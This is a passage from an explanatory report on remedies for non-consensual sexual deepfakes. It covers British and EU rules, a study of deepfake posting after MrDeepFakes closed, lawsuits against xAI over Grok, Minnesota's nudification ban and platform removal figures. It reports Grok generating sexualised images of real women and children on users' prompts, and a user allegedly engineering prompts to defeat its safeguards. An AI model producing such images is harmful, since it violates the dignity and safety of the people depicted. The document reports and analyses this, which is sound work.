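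"Swiftly" is no more precise than the DMCA's "expeditiously". The government announced in February 2026 that it wanted a 48-hour limit, and victims may want to check whether that is in force. Ofcom examines whether a company's systems are adequate and doesn't rule on individual pictures, so a victim's complaint can become evidence in an investigation but won't by itself produce an order to remove the fake.

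Ofcom, the British regulator, required platforms to complete an assessment of illegal content by 16 March 2025. It sent 4chan a formal demand for information and later fined it £20,000 for not answering, rather than for any particular image. 4chan, which is based in the United States, denies that Ofcom has any authority over it and has challenged the enforcement. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, describes a second pornography site that received a notice. Its administrators promised to follow the British rules on age checks but encouraged users to get around them with a VPN, which hides a visitor's location.

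Ofcom's investigation of X, opened in January 2026 over the Grok images, is a larger test. X has British users and revenue to lose. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and abuse, still finds significant gaps in the scope and enforcement of the British rules.

Some people at risk of prosecution misunderstand the law. In August 2025, a 4chan user quoted by Medeiros and colleagues assured others that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain because the law covered only child abuse material and revenge porn. Sharing it had in fact been a crime for 19 months, though making it was still legal because the creation offence was not yet in force.

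The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws, national or European, and standardises the complaint. Anyone can send a notice, including a friend who comes across the picture. It should contain:

- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, usually a web address
- the sender's name and email address, unless the notice concerns child sexual abuse
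- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

The host must confirm receipt of the notice, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell the sender the result and how to contest it. If a diligent host could see without detailed legal analysis that the picture is illegal, the host is treated as knowing about it once notified. It then loses its exemption from liability unless it acts promptly. A fake nude reported with a clear statement from the woman shown should usually meet that test. Regulators can also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA.

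The DSA protects the identity of a woman who is afraid of the poster better than a copyright notice does. The host must give the poster reasons for the removal but may name her only where strictly necessary, whereas X forwarded whole copyright notices in the Michigan test.

Because the DSA relies on other laws, her notice can be stronger in one country than in another. In any member state, she can cite the data protection rules described earlier. A 2024 directive on violence against women also requires every member state to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, and gives states until June 2027 to comply.

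### After MrDeepFakes closed

The argument for criminal law is that it discourages people from posting in the first place, which would spare victims from having to request removal. Only Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have measured this effect around the passage of the Take It Down Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, when the president had already promised to sign it, and MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May. If either event deterred people, posting should have fallen on other sites that carried the same material.

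The researchers looked at three sites. Website A is a large pornography forum with a separate section for deepfakes. Website B is an imageboard where users tag their uploads. The third is 4chan's "Adult Requests" board. The researchers withheld the names of the first two to avoid sending them visitors.

#### How the comparison works

Comparing posts before and after April 2025 would not be enough, because a site may be growing anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a method called synthetic control, which builds an estimate of what would have happened without the two events. For each deepfake section they took other sections of the same site, such as those for ordinary pornography, and gave each a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one. They chose the weights so that the blend tracked the deepfake section as closely as possible before the bill passed. If *y* is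 the number of posts in the deepfake section in a given week, *x*ⱼ the number in section *j*, and *w*ⱼ that section's weight, the gap for the week is

gap = *y* − Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

A gap near zero before the event and well above zero afterwards means that the deepfake section grew faster than the blend.

The study used placebo tests to check whether a gap could be due to chance. It treated each of the other sections in turn as if the law had targeted it, built a blend for that section and measured the gap between the two. It then divided each section's average squared gap after the event by its average squared gap before it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of the 27 sections, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

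| Site and section | Weekly measure | Average gap over 23 weeks | Rank in placebo test | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
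| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, so a gap of 737 is about half its normal traffic. The gap is about a third of normal traffic on the 4chan board and a ninth in Website B's AI section. None of the sections showed a significant fall.

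The 4chan result is the weakest statistically. With only ten boards to compare, the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.100, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant for that reason. A board picked at random would rank first one time in ten. An outage also took all of 4chan down from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the House vote. The comparison boards went down too, which partly controls for the outage, but users may not have returned to every board at the same rate.

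The board is still useful evidence of demand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened a thread, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake of a real person. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Domain seizures have mainly removed pictures of famous women, so they do little for most of the people named in these requests.

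#### Why the cause is uncertain

On Website A the gap opened too early, before the House had voted. Posts began to diverge from the blend in mid-March, and the difference was plain by mid-April. The researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, the British deadline for risk assessments, and repeated the analysis. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week and 103 contributors. The ratio of squared gaps for posts rose from 79 to 635, partly because the new "before" period excludes the weeks when the gap was already growing.

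Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, but acknowledge that they can't tell which. Alternatively, the section may have been growing for reasons unrelated to any law. AI image tools improved and spread quickly during 2025, which would have increased posting in deepfake sections much more than in the ordinary pornography sections that make up the blend. The pattern on Website B fits this explanation, because the AI-generated section outgrew its blend while the older "fakes" tag grew only as fast as its own. The AI-generated section also includes images of people who don't exist, so part of its growth may have involved no victim.

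The effects of the vote and the closure are even harder to separate, because the two events came a week apart and the data are weekly. If the law had discouraged 200 posts a week on Website A while the closure sent 937 there, the gap would be 737, the same as if the law had done nothing and the closure had sent 737. One event may also have caused the other. Some press coverage linked the provider's withdrawal to the bill, while Cole connects the closure to an investigation of the site by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, *Der Spiegel* and the research group Bellingcat. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the link with the bill as unconfirmed.

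They conclude that pressure moved the activity to other sites. Their evidence that activity did not shrink on these three sites is stronger than their evidence that it moved, because they did not follow individual users from MrDeepFakes. A simple migration is unlikely, since Website A had about 2,600 extra contributors over 23 weeks and only 1,880 people ever posted media on MrDeepFakes. The 2,600 may count some people twice, because anyone who had not posted for two months counted as newly active, and some people who had only watched on MrDeepFakes may have started posting elsewhere. Even so, a good part of the growth probably came from new people.

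Migration has happened before. MrDeepFakes opened within about a week of Reddit's ban on r/deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research on the 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex adverts closed after those laws, and within months adverts and visitors had increased on offshore sites.

The study measured how people responded to the threat of a law, not to the law as it now stands. Its data end on 30 September 2025, before the first conviction and the first seizure, and almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything within 48 hours. Many people doubted the threat. When somebody in the 4chan community that Medeiros and colleagues studied asked in October 2025 whether the new American law had led to any arrests, another user answered no, although federal prosecutors had had Strahler's case since June.

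Enforcement will also affect the three sites unevenly. Website A's hosting records point to Belize, and it uses several domains, registrars and mirror copies, so it could lose one address and stay online. Website B lists more than 700 names and publishers whose material it says it excludes. 4chan accepts requests under the Act, but its threads disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request.

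Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have published their data and code, with the site names removed, so others could extend the analysis into 2026. They would again face the difficulty that events happened close together. The removal duty began on 19 May 2026, the New York arrests became public within a day or so, and the first domain seizures followed about three weeks later.

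## Claims against the makers of image generators

The domain seizures of 2026 took pictures offline but did not shut down the software that makes them. A man who has nudified a woman's selfie can do it again before she finishes filling in a removal form. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which defends a state ban on nudification tools, compares removal laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room while the leak continues. It argues that a removal law helps only after somebody has seen the image, and a criminal law only if the police can identify the offender. More than half of victims don't know who made the pictures.

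A claim against the maker of the tool could prevent the next fake. The company that has faced the most such claims is xAI.

### The Grok episode

xAI put Grok on X in December 2024. Paying subscribers could tag it in a post, ask it to edit a picture and have it publish the result as a reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In August 2025 the company introduced a "spicy" mode that could produce photorealistic nudity, as PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) recounts. In December it opened image generation to every X user.

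Users soon began replying to women's photos with instructions to Grok such as "take her clothes off". One woman posted a fully clothed picture on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had altered it and published the result. Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. He had Grok put his own head on a man in a bikini and called the picture "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences".

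The estimate of three million sexualised images covers the 11 days after X launched one-click editing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified a random sample of 20,000 Grok images, found that about 65% were photorealistic and sexualised, and applied that share to the full set of roughly 4.6 million images. It also estimated that 23,000 appeared to show children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

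The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate more than the sampling does. It includes people in swimwear and underwear, and the count doesn't separate edits of real photographs from pictures of invented people. Three million is therefore an estimate of all the sexualised images the tool produced, and the number of sexual deepfakes was smaller. Ding and colleagues cite a separate Bloomberg figure of over 6,700 images an hour for Grok's output, while the three-million estimate implies about 11,400 an hour.

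xAI restricted the tool in stages.

| When (2026) | What changed | Pressure beforehand | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying subscribers could get images from Grok's replies on X | Days of press coverage and urgent questions from Ofcom | Free users could still make images on Grok's website, in its app and elsewhere on X |
| Mid-January | Grok's reply account stopped putting identifiable people in revealing swimwear or underwear | Ofcom's formal investigation, and blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | The limits did not extend to other platforms |
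| August | xAI had told a court that it would have to restrict image editing, but announced no change | Minnesota's ban, with penalties of up to $500,000 | Apparently everything |

Dataconomy describes the mid-January limits, and The Verge found that Grok was still complying with requests after them. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, but the threat became public only in April, when NBC News reported on a letter about it. It is therefore hard to say how much of the credit belongs to regulators and how much to Apple. Little of it belongs to lawsuits, because the first prominent one came on 15 January, after both changes. The data protection inquiries opened in February.

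### The suits against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, filed that first suit in New York. She says Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to undress her, and that xAI failed to act on her requests to remove the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She also accuses the company of retaliating by cutting off the income from her X account. Her lawyers call Grok a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed", theories they chose to avoid Section 230.

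A class action in San José, which began with Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), now has four plaintiffs. Three are X users who reported altered pictures of themselves in early January. The fourth says her father used Grok to turn childhood pictures of her into sexual ones. He didn't share them on X, so a removal request to X could not have helped her.

In a second class action, five people say that Grok made sexual images from photographs of them as children. One alleges that her stepfather made more than 7,000 images from a picture of her at age 11. She says xAI reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children but sent only the original photo, and did not answer when police asked for the generated ones. The plaintiffs are suing under federal laws against child abuse images and trafficking and under California's publicity statute, as well as for unfair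 competition and product defects, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*.

Two Arkansas families and a British MP have also sued. OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) records another suit, by a survivor of child abuse who says Grok made new abuse images out of real ones of her. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, has set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

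#### Who made the picture

Section 230 protects a service only where someone else provided the content, and the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The statute may therefore not protect xAI when Grok makes a fake nude, because xAI's own model generates the image.

xAI's best argument is that the user made the picture by supplying the photograph and the instruction. One of its defenders on X compared Grok to a pen, which doesn't decide what the writer puts on the page. An Ars Technica article, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, gives a good answer to this. The same instruction can produce different pictures, and the Copyright Office refuses to register such images partly because the user controls so little of the result.

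The Ninth Circuit's test also seems to favour the plaintiffs. Under *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a site loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The woman's selfie was lawful when the stranger uploaded it, and Grok generated the naked body that made the image unlawful. xAI could still reply that it offers a neutral tool and the unlawful idea was the user's, but that argument would be stronger for a blank image editor than for a product with a "spicy" mode.

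No court appears to have ruled on this question in the Grok cases. The judge in San José has ruled on procedural matters. He let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On 28 September he refused to pause the case or send it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

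The closest ruling on a chatbot's own output came in 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death go ahead, as Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reported. The judge treated the app as a product that could be defective, which helps the Grok plaintiffs with their design claims. The ruling was not based on Section 230, so it leaves the immunity question open.

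If the San José judge rejects a Section 230 defence, xAI will probably have to keep litigating, because the Ninth Circuit's August decision in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) bars an immediate appeal as of right. The plaintiffs could then demand internal documents about what xAI knew and when, and the company may worry more about disclosing those than about paying damages.

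#### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing criminal charges over sexual images of minors. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes it as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over output from its own system. xAI says Harwood engineered his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. The company's terms of service require users to cover losses they cause, so it wants him to pay if his alleged victims sue it.

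xAI also used the complaint to present its record, saying that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures also count against xAI, because they show how often people used Grok or X for such abuse.

Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* casts doubt on the strength of the company's suit against Harwood. Microsoft sued a group in 2024 over harmful images made with its tools, but it alleged that the group had stolen access keys, and there is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. xAI also has to show that he accepted its terms. In August, a California judge held in a separate privacy case that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given a user clear enough notice to form a contract, according to PPC Land. The ruling doesn't bind the Texas court where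 xAI filed, but Harwood could make the same argument there. Even a complete win for xAI would not remove any pictures, and the company is unlikely to recover much of its losses from one defendant.

### Consumer-protection suits against nudification sites

xAI can point out that people use Grok for colouring pages and restoring family photographs. A site that exists to undress women has no such defence, and public lawyers have found it an easier target.

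In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He used California's unfair competition law, which lets government lawyers sue a business for practices that break other laws, such as those against child abuse images. No victim had to come forward, own a photograph or find a copy of a fake. In June 2025 his office announced that ten sites had closed or become inaccessible in California.

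Ten out of 16 is a good result against operators who often hide their identities. But ten sites are a small part of the market, since an audit Indicator published a month later covered 85 nudification sites. The suit also did nothing about fakes the sites had already made, because customers had them.

### Minnesota's ban

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website or app from letting users nudify a picture or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part missing from the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person depicted. The Next Web (2026) reports that the law bans advertising such tools and sets penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, which fund services for victims of sexual assault. Victims can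 also sue.

The case behind the law shows why removal was not enough. One man had made sexual images of more than 80 women he knew, and the women could not request removal if they did not know where the pictures were. Jessica Guistolise, his friend for over 20 years, told legislators that he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. When she goes out to dinner, she still wonders who has seen the images he made.

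The Minnesota House passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate passed it by 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment.

#### The overbreadth objection

xAI accepts that Minnesota may act against fake nudes of real people. It objects to how much else the law covers. "Intimate part" comes from a criminal statute on sexual assault, where it includes the breast, buttocks, groin and inner thigh. xAI's complaint gives the example of a picture of the president and cabinet members bare-chested, according to News From The States. Legal Insurrection makes the same complaint about pictures that arguably contain no nudity.

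The state's lawyers reply that the law concerns what a person chose to show. A clothed man whom Grok puts in trunks hasn't made that choice, unlike a competitive swimmer who wears them. They add that satire is safe because a reasonable viewer wouldn't take it for real. The satire argument doesn't cover a realistic joke, but anyone can still make one in Photoshop, since the law exempts tools that require substantial human skill.

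The law also has no exception for consent, so a company could owe a penalty for editing a woman's own picture at her request. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) notes that Minnesota's highest court had already set out what a law on intimate images needs to survive strict First Amendment review, and says the legislature ignored that guidance. The state answers that a consenting adult can take a nude photograph instead. This is the state's weakest argument, because forbidding her to edit her own picture protects nobody. A better argument would be that the tool can't tell whether the person typing is the person in the picture.

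Finally, a company is liable even if it forbids nudification and tries to prevent it. At the maximum penalty, 2,000 violations would cost a billion dollars. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one, saying it failed to balance free speech with remedies for victims. The state's lawyers reply that xAI can clearly identify illegal uses, since it counts them, and that it can switch the feature off.

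Texas law is milder. According to Fortune (2026), the owner of a site or app is liable if it knew that the person shown had not consented, or if it fails to take the image down promptly after a complaint. This gives a careful company a defence, but the victim again has to find the picture first.

#### The courts so far

Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to let xAI block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. In September he wrote that xAI would have acted faster if it had feared serious harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state. The US Justice Department had taken xAI's side, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take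 on law* (2026).

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended the law while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear which objection persuaded the judges. The state says it will keep defending the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The ban was in force for two months, and no penalty under it appears to have been reported.

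One of Minnesota's arguments could help xAI in California. The state's lawyers say that Grok is only a tool and that its users create the images, so xAI has no speech of its own to defend. They cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit gave a website Section 230 protection because its features merely helped users communicate. If judges accept that Grok's images come from its users, xAI can quote them against the plaintiffs in San José. Conversely, the more xAI treats the images as its own speech, the weaker its claim to Section 230 protection becomes.

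### Bans in Britain and the EU

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudification tools, in addition to the offences of making and sharing the images. It had already proposed to criminalise AI tools designed to produce child abuse images. In the EU, the European Parliament and national governments both backed adding systems that make non-consensual intimate images to the AI Act's prohibited practices. Companies and victims will need to check which of these rules are now in force. The First Amendment does not apply in Britain or the EU, so a company in xAI's position would have a harder time getting a ban suspended there.

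The wording of such bans matters more than their number. A ban on tools designed for nudification covers the sites Chiu sued but may not cover Grok, which does many other things. Ding and colleagues found that Tennessee's law depends on what the software was designed for, whereas Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a developer whose technology someone has used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The Arkansas approach could cover Grok without making xAI liable for every image that gets past its safeguards.

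### The parts of the supply chain that each claim can reach

Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind these images into 11 categories, from training data to payment processors. Among the main categories, victims have a legal claim at each end of the chain and little recourse in the middle.

| Part of the chain | What can reach it | What limits the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Product-defect suits, Arkansas's law | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
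| Nudification sites and chatbots | Consumer-protection suits, victims' suits, bans such as Minnesota's | Operators abroad, Section 230 and First Amendment defences |
| Sites that share models | Mostly their own rules | Users move the models elsewhere |
| App stores | Mostly their own rules | Removals tend to follow bad publicity |
| Hosts, sign-in services and payment companies | Mostly their own terms, letters from officials | Companies can decline |
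| Social networks | Copyright notices, the Take It Down Act, European law | Each request covers one image and its exact copies at most |
| Search engines | Copyright notices, data protection law, their own rules | The page stays online |

Companies that provide hosting, sign-in, app stores and payments for these tools have a good deal of power over them. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of the 85 nudification sites in Indicator's audit, and Google provided the sign-in button for 53. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to payment companies asking them to stop serving sellers of such tools, which put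 the companies on notice but did not oblige them to act.

Ding and colleagues describe a case in which pressure on one company moved the problem to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models of real people. Users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger host.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that developers and model-sharing sites are the bottlenecks, because a small number of them supply many apps. Their best evidence is a comparison of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both from 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual content out of DALL-E 2's training data and kept the model on its own servers. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on data containing pornography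 and child abuse images. Users could easily switch off its filter. Other tools soon let people train such a model to reproduce someone's face from three to five photographs.

The two releases differed in both training data and control over the model, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. It does suggest that a developer's choices before release have more effect than any later legal claim. The same pattern is appearing in video. The researchers found that variants of Wan, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 94% of the sexual AI videos they could count on Civitai. They also accounted for 91% of the other videos there, so Wan's share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its popularity.

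The plaintiffs in the second class action are testing whether American law can hold a developer liable at this stage. According to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, they added Stability AI as a defendant in July 2026, alleging that it trained its models on child abuse images and released them without adequate safeguards, and that others then built nudification apps on them. A win could make developers more careful about the next model, but anyone who has downloaded the existing ones could still run them on their own computer, with no chatbot, app store or payment company involved.

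## What platforms, regulators and helplines report about removals

Nobody can recall an image model that people have already downloaded, so victims will keep finding fakes online and asking companies to remove them. Several companies publish figures on how often they remove content on request. Microsoft's figures are the most useful for comparing claims because it reports separately on copyright, data protection and intimate images.

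### Three claims at Microsoft

In the first half of 2026, Bing accepted 99.71% of the web addresses listed in copyright notices, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. Over the same period, it accepted 45% of the addresses that people in Europe and Russia asked it to hide from searches for their names, according to Microsoft's *"Right to be Forgotten" Requests*. Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* shows that in 2025 the company acted on 723 of 1,086 requests (66.57%) about intimate images, real or AI-made.

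Part of the 33-point gap comes from how Microsoft counts. Taken at face value, the gap means that a woman who finds a fake nude of herself through Bing should send a copyright notice if she can.

Microsoft measures copyright removals by web address and intimate-image removals by request. The average copyright notice listed 43 addresses. If a woman reports ten pages in one request and Bing hides nine, the copyright method gives a removal rate of 90%. The intimate-image method gives either 100% or 0%, and Microsoft doesn't explain which.

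The copyright figure also leaves out notices that failed a preliminary check, which may include those with no signature. The intimate-image figure covers every request received, so an incomplete report of a nude counts as a failure. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To bring the copyright rate down to 66.57%, Microsoft would have had to discard about 127 million addresses at the preliminary check, one for every two it counted. The company says its data include more than 95% of the copyright requests sent to Bing. If the discarded notices all fall within the missing 5% and were of average length, counting them would still leave the acceptance rate at about 95%.

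The two kinds of request also come from very different senders. Bing received about 33,000 copyright notices a day, while Microsoft received about three intimate-image requests a day across all the services it counted. At that volume, software almost certainly sends and answers most of the copyright notices. The 99.71% figure mainly reflects how Bing treats bulk lists of pirated books and films, so it is a poor guide to how Bing would treat a woman's copyright claim over a selfie.

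Microsoft does not explain the 363 intimate-image requests it did not act on. Some may have concerned consensual pictures or pages that were already gone, and others may have come from genuine victims. Microsoft also gives no removal times for any of the three claims.

The data protection rate covers every kind of personal information, including old news stories. It also varies widely by country. Bing accepted 56% of the web addresses reported from the United Kingdom and 22% of those from Germany, although the two countries' rules are nearly the same. The difference probably comes more from what people complain about than from the law.

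### The other platforms

Google received copyright complaints about more than five billion addresses in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. It removed 54% of them and rejected only about 3%. Another 8% were duplicates, and 35% were not in its index, so Google put them on a blocklist to keep them out of future results. The removal rate is about 95% if it covers only the addresses that Google either removed or rejected, although the overall rate of 54% looks much worse than Bing's record.

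One company, Link-Busters, sent more than 3.2 billion of the addresses on behalf of book publishers. Complaints about deepfakes would be too few to notice in such a total, since the nearly 30,000 addresses in WIRED's count of them equal about three minutes of Google's intake in 2025. Another bulk sender, MG Premium, enforces copyright for the owner of Pornhub and reported 390 million addresses. At least one large group of studios therefore has the means to complain about face-swapped copies of its videos, but whether it does so is unclear.

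Reddit seems to examine copyright claims more closely than X did in the Michigan test. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that from January to June 2026 Reddit received 66,221 notices covering 465,803 items. It removed 55% of the items and rejected 30% of the notices outright. One rejected notice was about a photo of the sender's business card, on which Reddit found nothing creative to protect.

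Reddit users sent 688 counter-notices, about one for every hundred notices, and Reddit accepted 221 of them. Most of these disputes probably did not involve intimate images, but the low number fits the expectation that few anonymous harassers will use a procedure that requires their real names.

Tumblr judged 46% of the 2,811 copyright notices it received in the second half of 2025 to be valid, according to its *Government Information Requests* page. It separately listed 454 notices about gambling spam, none of which led to a removal for copyright infringement. Including them would lower the rate to about 40%. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, complains in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit the notice system.

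Tumblr forwards every formally complete copyright notice to the user who posted the material, even if it removes nothing. A woman with a weak copyright claim could therefore reveal her name and address to her harasser without getting the picture removed.

Snap publishes the speed figures that the others leave out, but it sorts reports by its own rules and has no separate category for intimate images shared without consent. From July to December 2025, users reported sexual content 8.2 million times, and Snap took action 4.2 million times, or in about 51% of cases. The median time was one minute, according to Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026). The report also lists 61.8% for sexual content under a heading about the share of reports enforced, but that figure is the category's share of all enforcement actions.

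The figures for impersonation are much worse. Users reported it 728,514 times, and Snap acted on 2,626 of those reports, about 0.4%. Many of the reports may have been mistaken or frivolous. The median response time was under a minute, but Snap times only the reports it acts on, so that figure leaves out the other 99.6%, including any that were valid.

| Company and period | Claim | Received | Acted on | Median time, if given |
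|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | Copyright | Over 5 billion addresses | 54% | – |
| Bing, January–June 2026 | Copyright | 254.7 million addresses | 99.71% | – |
| Reddit, January–June 2026 | Copyright | 465,803 items | 55% | – |
| Tumblr, July–December 2025 | Copyright | 2,811 notices | 46% judged valid | – |
| Bing, January–June 2026 | Data protection | 46,510 addresses | 45% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Intimate images | 1,086 requests | 66.57% | – |
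| Snap, July–December 2025 | Own rule on sexual content | 8.2 million reports | 51% | 1 minute |
| Snap, July–December 2025 | Own rule on impersonation | 728,514 reports | 0.4% | Under 1 minute |

The copyright rates alone range from 46% to 99.71%, so differences in counting methods and in who files can be as large as any difference between claims. The Michigan test is much smaller than these datasets, but it is better evidence about the choice of claim because the researchers posted ten copies of each picture and reported half through each form.

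The totals that companies publicise often also include material they found without a user report. Snap separates the two. Without that separation, someone might divide all 5.8 million of its actions against sexual content by the 8.2 million user reports and get 70% instead of 51%. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, a trade-press summary. That total included comments for the first time, so it can't be used to judge whether TikTok had become stricter.

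Meta removed more than 344,000 adverts for nudification apps between November 2025 and January 2026 and sent legal warnings to 46 companies, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Those removals may have prevented some fakes, but the update does not include how many people asked Meta to remove an intimate image or how many succeeded.

None of these companies reports how often a removed picture came back.

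### The EU's common template

The EU now requires companies to use one template for their content moderation reports under the Digital Services Act, to make such figures easier to compare. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU had to publish their first reports in this format by the end of February 2026 and must report twice a year. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026) explains that the template divides the data by month, country and 15 categories of content. Companies must state how many notices they received from users and from officially approved "trusted flaggers", what they did about them and how long it took.

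The categories describe the content, not the legal claim. A company could file a sexual deepfake under "cyber violence" or under another heading, such as privacy violations. The narrower subcategories are optional, so someone looking for the removal rate for fake nudes may find only a rate that mixes them with stalking and threats.

Tumblr's figures for EU notices are also limited by small numbers. The platform, which is too small to count as a very large platform, received about 120 notices of illegal content in six months. Seven alleged a privacy violation and seven concerned sexually explicit material, so one more or one fewer removal in either group would have changed that group's removal rate by 14 percentage points.

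Search engines barely appear in this system. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists 31 government orders in the first half of 2026, two of them about adult sexual material, with a median resolution time of nine hours. But the report covers only what Bing's own users provide, such as images they upload to search with. The owners of websites in Bing's index don't count as users, so the report excludes decisions to delist pages showing fake nudes.

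### Reporting under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to publish anything about the requests they receive. On the day the removal duty began, Riana Pfefferkorn proposed in Techdirt that they should add the requests to their regular transparency reports anyway. Besides the number of requests and the share refused, she asked for:

- the average time to removal
- the number of removals later reversed
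- the number of different people depicted
- the split between adults and minors
- the companies that file as agents, and how many requests each one sends
- the treatment of accounts that attract several requests

Counting people would show whether a thousand reported pictures came from a thousand women or from one woman who had to report them all. Naming the agents who file reports would show whether a few bulk filers dominate the data, as they do in copyright.

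Pfefferkorn also asked how platforms will classify a request that fits several laws. A platform could count a request to remove a minor's nude selfie as a Take It Down request, a report of child sexual abuse material, a copyright complaint or a terms-of-service violation. Two platforms that handled identical requests could therefore publish quite different numbers. She expects companies won't publish an average removal time unless it is under 48 hours.

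Her list doesn't ask whether the picture reappeared. A platform could answer every question well while the same women file again each month.

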